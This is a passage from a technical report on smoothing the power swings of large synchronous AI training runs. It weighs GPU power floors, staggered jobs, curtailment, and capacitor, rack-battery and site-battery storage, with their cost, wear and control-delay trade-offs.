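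The example run misses the limit by much less. Its GPUs account for only 55 of the site's 100 MW, and 20 percent of 55 MW is 11 MW.

Half of this range comes from the peaks, which *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) explains with measurements on AMD's MI300X. AI programs switch between light and heavy operations within a millisecond, but the chip adjusts its clock at most once a millisecond. When a heavy operation begins, the clock may still be set for a light one, so power can overshoot. In the AI programs tested, about 80 percent of the overshoots stayed below 1.2 times TDP. The largest reached 1.7 times TDP, but that happened less than 1 percent of the time.

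Many of these peaks should cancel out across a site. Ardestani and colleagues found that GPUs in the same synchronous run peak a few milliseconds apart, which is enough to spread out a one-millisecond overshoot. That gap is too short to spread out the longer peaks that can occur as all the GPUs resume computing, but the rack's power supplies normally absorb those.

If no peaks reach the grid, a 90 percent floor leaves the example run with a swing of 5.5 MW, well within the limit. The swing from Choukse and colleagues' 100 MW job would be right at the limit. An operator who needs a smaller swing can use a program like Firefly to raise the floor from 90 to 100 percent, but this uses more energy and slows training somewhat.

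### Later NVIDIA systems

NVIDIA's newer systems rely less on burning power to fill each dip. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a power cap that rises gradually at the start of a run, capacitors in the rack that absorb the swings within each step, and GPUs that burn power mainly when a run stops. The burning ends immediately if the run resumes; otherwise, the GPUs reduce their power at a rate the grid can tolerate.

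The newer settings in NVIDIA's manual fit this division of labor. An operator can set a second, lower floor for periods when the GPU is working. The GPU switches to the main floor only when its average power over a chosen period falls too far, so a normal dip needn't make it burn extra power. The main floor can also follow the GPU's recent average power instead of staying at a fixed percentage.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, continues this trend. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet attributes its power smoothing to rack-level capacitors and doesn't mention burning power.

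### Staggering the start of jobs

A site with several training jobs can reduce its swings without wasting energy by starting the jobs at slightly different times. If two jobs have equal power oscillations of size A and frequency f, and their dips coincide, delaying one by t seconds gives a combined oscillation of

A_total = 2A × |cos(πft)|

At 1 Hz, a delay of half a second cancels the oscillation completely.

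*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (Zhu, Tian and Xu, 2026) simulates a site that averages about 15 MW and runs many independent jobs, none of which can wait more than four seconds.

| | Start immediately | Random delays | Coordinated delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of power | 0.93 MW | 0.55 MW | 0.49 MW |
| Highest minus lowest power | 4.7 MW | 3.5 MW | 3.2 MW |
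| Reduction in mean-square fluctuation, 0.2–2 Hz | – | 67% | 74% |

The full range of power fell by only about a third. The mean-square figures make the improvement look larger because they involve squaring. Random delays, which need no forecasting, achieved most of the benefit.

A site with a single synchronous run has no other run to stagger it against. If the operator of the example run delayed half of the replicas by 0.4 seconds in each step, the other half would finish early and wait. All of them would then exchange gradients together, as before. The step would take 2.4 seconds instead of 2, and the power would still dip.

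Staggering two large runs would have limited benefit. If two 50 MW runs both had two-second steps, delaying one by a second would halve the swing to 22 MW and cancel the component at 0.5 Hz. But the site's power would dip every second, and the component at 1 Hz would remain 26 MW, the same as if the dips coincided. The runs would also have to maintain the one-second delay. If one run's steps took 2.02 seconds, the two would drift in and out of phase every three and a half minutes. Each restart after a failure would change the delay.

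### Curtailing a smoothed run

Smoothing makes a power reduction look larger. Suppose the operator caps the example run's GPUs at 750 watts and, for simplicity, the dips still take up a fifth of each step. The average draw per GPU changes as follows:

| | Before the cap | With the cap | Reduction for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 842 W | 642 W | 11 MW |
| 90% floor | 980 W | 735 W | 13.5 MW |

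Both runs slow down by about the same amount, but the smoothed run sheds 2.5 MW more because the cap lowers the filler too. The smoothed run still draws about 5 MW more than the unsmoothed one during the event. A grid operator that pays for reductions would be paying partly to cut power that the site was burning on purpose, though for the grid's benefit.

The operator could also switch off the filler, which would cut the site's average draw by 7.6 MW without losing any training. But the full 44 MW swing would return while the grid was already short of power, so this makes sense only if a battery can take over the smoothing.

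The cap and the floor can conflict. A GPU can't stay both below 750 watts and above 900, so the operator has to lower the floor along with the cap. A floor that follows the GPU's average power would fall automatically. With filler software, the GPU's power limit overrides the floor, because it applies to the training job and the filler together. If the filler can draw 800 watts, a 750-watt cap would leave almost no swing in the GPU's power.

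However, a cap could disrupt the timing the software relies on. At a lower clock speed, Meta's test instructions take longer even when the GPU is otherwise idle, so a smoother calibrated at full speed might stop filling dips just as the curtailment begins. Oracle reduces this problem by adjusting its measurements for the clock speed. Operators should calibrate the smoother at both the normal and capped speeds.

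Smoothing makes it harder to cut power quickly. At a ramp-down rate of 1.5 watts per second, the example run's GPUs take about eight minutes to reach idle power after the run stops. That is fast enough for most curtailment programs but too slow for Texas's Fast Frequency Response, unless the operator can turn off the ramp limit first.

The GB200 can store several preset profiles, so an operator could prepare one for normal training and another with a lower power floor and a faster ramp-down for curtailment. The software that sends power caps would have to switch the profile at the same time. NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software, still a preview for developers, already adjusts GPUs' operating limits when a grid event reduces a site's power budget, so it would be a sensible place to add profile switching.

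## Smoothing power with capacitors and batteries

Storage can level a run's power without using extra electricity. It charges while the GPUs exchange gradients and discharges while they compute. A storage device's power rating, in megawatts, limits how fast it can charge or discharge, and its energy capacity, in megawatt-hours, limits how much energy it can hold.

### How much storage the example run needs

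Suppose a site's power swings by A megawatts, and the dip takes up a fraction d of a step lasting T seconds. To hold the draw at its average, the storage needs an energy capacity, in megajoules, of

E = A × d × (1 − d) × T

Smoothing requires the most energy storage when the dip lasts half the step. A 50 MW swing over a two-second step then requires 25 megajoules, or about 7 kWh. The example run, with a 44 MW swing and a 0.4-second dip, needs only 3.9 kWh. Its storage would charge at 35 MW during the dip and discharge at 9 MW for the rest of the step. With 20-second steps, it would need ten times the energy capacity but the same power.

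A sudden stop requires far more storage. If all 100 MW of load disappears at once and the power drawn from the grid must fall steadily over 15 minutes, the storage absorbs an average of 50 MW during that time, or 12.5 MWh. Pausing the run in place removes about 60 MW, so the same 15-minute decline requires 7.5 MWh.

| Task | Power | Energy | Time at full power | Suitable storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
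| Level a 50 MW swing in a two-second step | 25 MW | 7 kWh | 1 second | Capacitors |
| Turn an instant 100 MW stop into a 15-minute ramp | 100 MW | 12.5 MWh | 7.5 minutes | Rack batteries or a site battery |
| Cover a 25% curtailment for three hours | 25 MW | 75 MWh | 3 hours | Site battery |

A capacitor stores electric charge without a chemical reaction, so it can charge and discharge within milliseconds, many millions of times. It holds little energy for its size. In the power supplies of NVIDIA's GB300 racks, capacitors fill about half the volume and store 65 joules per GPU. Across 55,000 GPUs that is 1 kWh, a quarter of what the example run needs. That much energy would level a dip of about 0.09 seconds but not one of 0.4 seconds.

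Batteries hold much more energy than capacitors, but their cells can discharge only at a limited rate. The cells in a Stanford prototype described below need at least 25 minutes to empty. A pack of such cells that could absorb 100 MW would have to hold about 42 MWh, even though the 15-minute ramp uses only 12.5 MWh. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit in a simulated data center whose load changed by up to 336 MW in a second. A 50 MW battery didn't have enough power to smooth the fast changes, but a 150 MW battery did much better.

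### Where to put it

Storage smooths power only for the equipment upstream of it. A site battery protects the grid, but the transformers and uninterruptible power supplies inside the data center still carry the full power swing. With 36 GPUs per rack, as at Meta, the example run fills about 1,528 racks, and each rack's power draw swings by 28 kW.

| Location | Equipment it protects | Swing that gets through if one unit fails |
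|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Everything upstream of the rack's power supplies | Part of one rack's 28 kW |
| Rack | Everything upstream of the rack | 28 kW |
| Row of 20 racks | The site's main transformers and the grid | 0.6 MW |
| Site | The grid and the site's own generators | 44 MW |

In a synchronous run, the power draw of all 1,528 racks rises and falls together, so one shared battery must supply as much power and store as much energy as separate rack batteries combined. Sharing storage usually saves money because the users' peaks don't coincide. If the racks fluctuated independently, most of their swings would cancel, and the shared battery could be about 1/39 the size.

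Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in the racks, which already contain equipment to convert alternating current to the direct current that batteries use. Jensen and colleagues add that a developer can buy rack storage as the site grows, whereas a battery for the whole site has to be big enough for the expected peak from the start.

Sharing helps more when the loads are only partly synchronized. In *Multi-Timescale Deliverability of Shared Hybrid Storage for AI Data Center Campuses*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated four data centers in which a quarter of the copies of a recorded workload ran in step. One shared system smoothed about 91 percent as well as four local ones with the same total capacity. It lost 62 percent less energy, because the local systems sometimes charged at one data center while discharging at another, but it cost only $0.6 million less out of $11.7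 million. In a synchronous run, the local systems would charge and discharge together, so most of the energy saving would disappear.

### EasyRider, a rack battery that doesn't wait for software

Jensen and colleagues built their prototype, EasyRider, to sit between a rack and the rest of the site's power system. It has three main parts:

1. A filter of capacitors and coils removes fluctuations faster than about 4 Hz.
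2. A converter holds the rack's voltage constant.
3. A battery absorbs or supplies the slower changes.

If the rack's power falls by 8 kW, the battery immediately starts charging at 8 kW, so the power drawn from the grid doesn't change at first. The charging power then falls by about 10 percent of its remaining value each second, and the grid draw settles at the new level after about 30 seconds. Analog circuits do all of this, and software only makes slow corrections to the battery's charge.

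The same team derives the battery's minimum size in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). If power changes by ΔP and the battery's current fades at a rate β, the energy is

E = ΔP / β

For 8 kW and a rate of 0.1 per second, that is 80 kilojoules, or 22 watt-hours. The prototype's battery holds about 7.4 kWh, over 300 times as much. The team oversized it on purpose, and a much smaller one couldn't have supplied enough power.

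The prototype can power a 10 kW load, and its parts cost about $3,500. Jensen and colleagues tested it with a replayed power trace from a large training run and with a server that had two old GPUs. The draw from the supply never changed by more than 10 percent of the rated power per second.

With one of these units on every rack, the example run's 44 MW swing would shrink to about 1.4 MW. If each step took 20 seconds, the swing would shrink only to about 13 MW, because each dip would last long enough for the battery's charging to fade noticeably.

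A crash is harder to smooth. At the prototype's settings, a 60 MW drop would reach the grid at up to 6 MW per second, 72 times the illustrative limit of 5 MW per minute. Meeting that limit would take about 12 MWh of storage, twice what a steady ramp would need, because EasyRider's ramp starts at the maximum rate and then gradually slows.

Nobody has yet tested EasyRider on a live cluster. Extrapolating from one rack to many is fairly safe, since the racks in a synchronous run all follow the same power pattern, but scaling from 10 kW to a rack that draws five or ten times as much still needs to be demonstrated.

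### Pairing a battery with something faster

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives lithium-ion storage a response time of about 100 milliseconds, too slow for the fastest changes in a training load. Several studies therefore pair a battery with a supercapacitor, a capacitor that stores an unusually large amount of energy, or with a flywheel, which stores energy in a spinning mass. A filter splits the load's fluctuations, sending the slow part to the battery and the fast part to the other device.

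*Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (Ko, Zhu and Shim, 2025) simulates a 30 MW battery that handles power changes below about 0.2 Hz and a 10 MW supercapacitor that handles those above 0.4 Hz. Together they kept the power supplied by the grid nearly constant, except when a job started and the supercapacitor reached its power limit. With this split, the supercapacitor would absorb most of the power swings in the example run, which start at 0.5 Hz. If each step took 20 seconds, the battery would absorb most of them.

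*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated seven 50 MW data centers on a model of the northeastern US grid. A battery alone left large spikes whenever the workload changed phase. Adding a supercapacitor and a controller that looked 0.64 seconds ahead greatly reduced them. This combined system cut the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator to 1.3 millihertz, from 15.1 with no storage. However, the simulation gave the controller an exact forecast of the load, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary steps, because they repeat, but not for a crash.

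In Meng and colleagues' simulation, fast power fluctuations were 30 percent smaller with a battery and flywheel than with a battery alone of the same total power and energy, but the combination cost 76 percent more. It was no better at smoothing slow changes.

Some newer controllers target the frequencies at which power swings most affect the grid. *Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) notes that a small leftover swing near one of the grid's natural frequencies can do more harm than a larger one at another frequency. For a simple oscillator with a damping ratio of 0.05, a 1 MW swing at the natural frequency has the same effect as a 30 MW swing at twice that frequency. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) chooses the controller's settings by running many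 simulated workloads. Both methods have been tested only in simulation.

### When a site battery reacts late

A rack battery can measure its load directly, but a site battery usually depends on a signal from a meter some distance away, and the delay can make the power swing worse. Meng and colleagues assume that a battery starts to respond after 70 milliseconds. With that delay, at the end of each dip in the example run, the GPUs would return to full power while the battery was still charging at 35 MW, and the site would draw 135 MW for 70 milliseconds, well above its normal peak.

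A delay of even 10 milliseconds can be too long for a controller that tries to cancel the load's alternating current directly. At 60 Hz, each cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so the battery's current would arrive more than half a cycle late. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of this problem, run at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with a 300 MW battery. The battery canceled the fluctuations completely when there was no delay, but no longer smoothed them effectively when the delay was 9 to 11 milliseconds.

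To compensate for the delay, they predict the present current from the delayed signal. The wave repeats regularly, so the controller can shift it forward in time. The controller also extrapolates the wave's size from recent changes. This reduced the swing from 375 MW to 47 MW. With delays of about 20 milliseconds, the reduction was still 80 percent.

But the prediction also increased fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz, by 24 percent with the 10-millisecond delay and by about 100 percent with the 20-millisecond one. These fluctuations were small to begin with, but turbine shafts have natural frequencies in that range, so an operator with generators nearby should check them.

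Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025) describes another way to avoid the delay, called grid-forming control. The battery's electronics hold their own voltage steady, so current flows in or out as soon as the load changes, without waiting for a measurement. Tesla says this removes at least 70 percent of the fast variation. Lyu and colleagues cite another study in which grid-forming batteries compensated for only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations, depending on the grid.

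### What operators have installed

The best-known site battery at a training center is at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which it describes as backup for outages and periods of high demand. Tesla says the site uses them to smooth the AI load and respond to grid requests. Both accounts can be true, but a battery that must keep enough charge for an outage has less capacity for the other uses.

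xAI itself has published little about how the batteries perform. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) quotes a post from the company's Memphis account welcoming more Megapacks, which describes the product but gives no measurements. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, said in 2024 that the Memphis site's power shifted by 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

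Tesla's slides also include field results from tests above 25 MW. A generator's output, frequency and bearing movement all became steadier when the batteries were on. Tesla sells the batteries and doesn't name the site, but these results are better evidence than a simulation would be that a site battery can protect a generator from a training load.

Microsoft says it developed on-site storage with partners to mask power fluctuations at its Fairwater data centers, alongside software that runs filler work and power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves. It does not give the storage's size or any test results. Microsoft says in the same account that it left out uninterruptible power supplies and on-site generators for the GPUs because the grid supply is reliable enough.

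NVIDIA's capacitors are part of a commercial product, so they may already be the most widely used storage of this kind. When NVIDIA tested them on a power shelf in a GB200 rack that was training a language model, peak demand from the grid fell by 30 percent and the rapid fluctuations largely disappeared. The dips in that test were probably short, because the capacitors hold so little energy.

### Wear, losses and cost

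The example run takes 43,200 steps a day, and each step would pass 3.9 kWh through its storage, for a daily total of about 169 MWh. How much this wears a battery depends heavily on the battery's size. An uninterruptible power supply that can run the site for five minutes holds about 8.3 MWh, so smoothing would put it through the equivalent of 20 full cycles a day. Tesla estimates that such a battery would last about a year and that a Megapack would last more than 20 years.

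This difference could explain some of the early failures Bloomberg reported, in which batteries that absorbed power swings needed replacing within months or weeks. But those reports don't give the batteries' sizes.

Very shallow cycles also wear a battery less than deep ones for the same total energy. EasyRider's battery uses less than 1 percent of its capacity. Jensen and colleagues' aging model predicts a life of about 60 years with one power trace and 10 years with a more demanding one. The 60-year figure is hard to take literally, since electronics and other parts would fail first. In their paper on the active filter, they say more experiments on battery life are needed.

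Smoothing can use up battery cycles that an operator wanted for curtailment. *Watts vs. Bytes* (2026), which studies batteries for a 100 MW data center, considers limits of half a cycle to two cycles a day. Leveling the example run would put a 113 MWh battery through 1.5 cycles a day. Capacitors avoid this problem. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that supercapacitors withstand extremely frequent cycling with minimal wear.

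Energy losses are modest. If a battery loses 5 percent when charging and 5 percent when discharging, leveling the example run wastes about 0.8 MW. By comparison, a 900-watt power floor wastes 7.6 MW and still leaves a 5.5 MW swing.

The purchase price is a bigger obstacle. At EasyRider's 35 cents per watt, the parts for all 1,528 racks would cost about $26 million, assuming 49.2 kW per rack. For a site battery, Meng and colleagues assume a cost of about $237 per kilowatt-hour of energy plus $905 per kilowatt of power, and they keep the battery between 20 and 90 percent full. Under those assumptions, covering the three-hour curtailment takes a 25 MW, 113 MWh battery costing about $50 million. The unit costs are for smaller commercial batteries, so a large buyer might pay less.

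Capping the GPUs for the same event would lose at least 0.75 hours of progress, or about 41,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $124,000, so the battery would pay for itself after about 400 events. If the grid operator called on the site for 200 hours a year, in three-hour events, payback would take six years, not counting maintenance or interest.

A battery is easier to justify if it lets the site connect to the grid sooner. Tesla's slides describe utilities that let sites either wait about five years for grid upgrades or connect now and accept occasional power cuts. At the same price, the example run's GPUs are worth $165,000 an hour, so a $50 million battery would pay for itself by bringing them online 13 days earlier.

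### When the battery is already empty

After a three-hour event, the battery needs about 83 MWh to recharge. If the site's connection allows 110 MW, the run can continue at full speed while the battery charges at 10 MW, which takes more than eight hours.

If the connection allows only 100 MW, the run has to slow down to free power for recharging the battery. Freeing 10 MW with a power cap would slow the run by 10 or 11 percent, so it would lose nearly 0.9 hours of progress over eight hours. This is slightly more than it would have lost by capping the GPUs during the event and not using the battery. A site battery therefore saves training time only if the site has spare grid capacity afterward, or if the run would have been idle anyway.

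A second request may also come before the battery is full. After four hours of charging at 10 MW, the battery could deliver about 36 MWh. The operator could use it to cover the full 25 MW for almost an hour and a half and then cap the GPUs, or to cover 12 MW for all three hours with a lighter cap throughout. The second option delays training less if each additional megawatt cut from the GPUs slows training more than the last, as on Meta's curve.

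A full battery causes the opposite problem, because it can't absorb the surplus when a run crashes. The example run fails about once an hour, so a crash during a three-hour event is likely. To be ready for a 60 MW drop or return at any time, the battery needs 7.5 MWh of empty space at the start of the event and 7.5 MWh of charge left at the end. It therefore needs 90 MWh of usable capacity instead of 75.

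The charge can also drift during ordinary training because of losses and small control errors. EasyRider's battery rose from its target of 50 percent to about 62 percent after a few hours without correction, and the software brought it back within 20 minutes. In You and colleagues' simulation, a supercapacitor controlled by fixed rules began to drain noticeably within 12 minutes. Operators who rely on storage should monitor its charge as closely as its power.

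### Combining storage with chip-level smoothing

Choukse and colleagues propose dividing the work between rack storage and the GPUs. The storage smooths the power swings within each training step, which are constant but need little energy to smooth. The GPUs' firmware or filler software handles starts and stops, which are rarer but need much more energy, and takes over if the storage runs out.

The example run's numbers support this division. Turning a 60 MW drop into a 15-minute ramp takes about 1,900 times as much energy as leveling one step. At Meng and colleagues' prices, a site battery used only for these ramps would cost about $57 million, almost all of it for power capacity. Ramping the GPUs down after a crash instead uses about 2.7 MWh, or $1.7 million of electricity a year with one crash an hour and a price of $70 per megawatt-hour. A dedicated battery would therefore take more than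 30 years to recover its cost. A site that already has a battery for curtailment should use it for ramps as well.

The two systems have to share information for this to work. If the rack storage is nearly empty, the GPUs must get that signal before the next rise in power so that they can increase their draw more slowly. If it is nearly full, they must be ready to burn power during the next dip. Choukse and colleagues tested the storage part only in simulation and haven't published a test of the combined system.

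They also recommend a separate monitor that checks the site's power for oscillations at dangerous frequencies, in case the smoothing fails. It would first slow the GPUs and, if that didn't help, disconnect part of the load. Disconnection would have to be a last resort, because it replaces the oscillation with a sudden drop in load.
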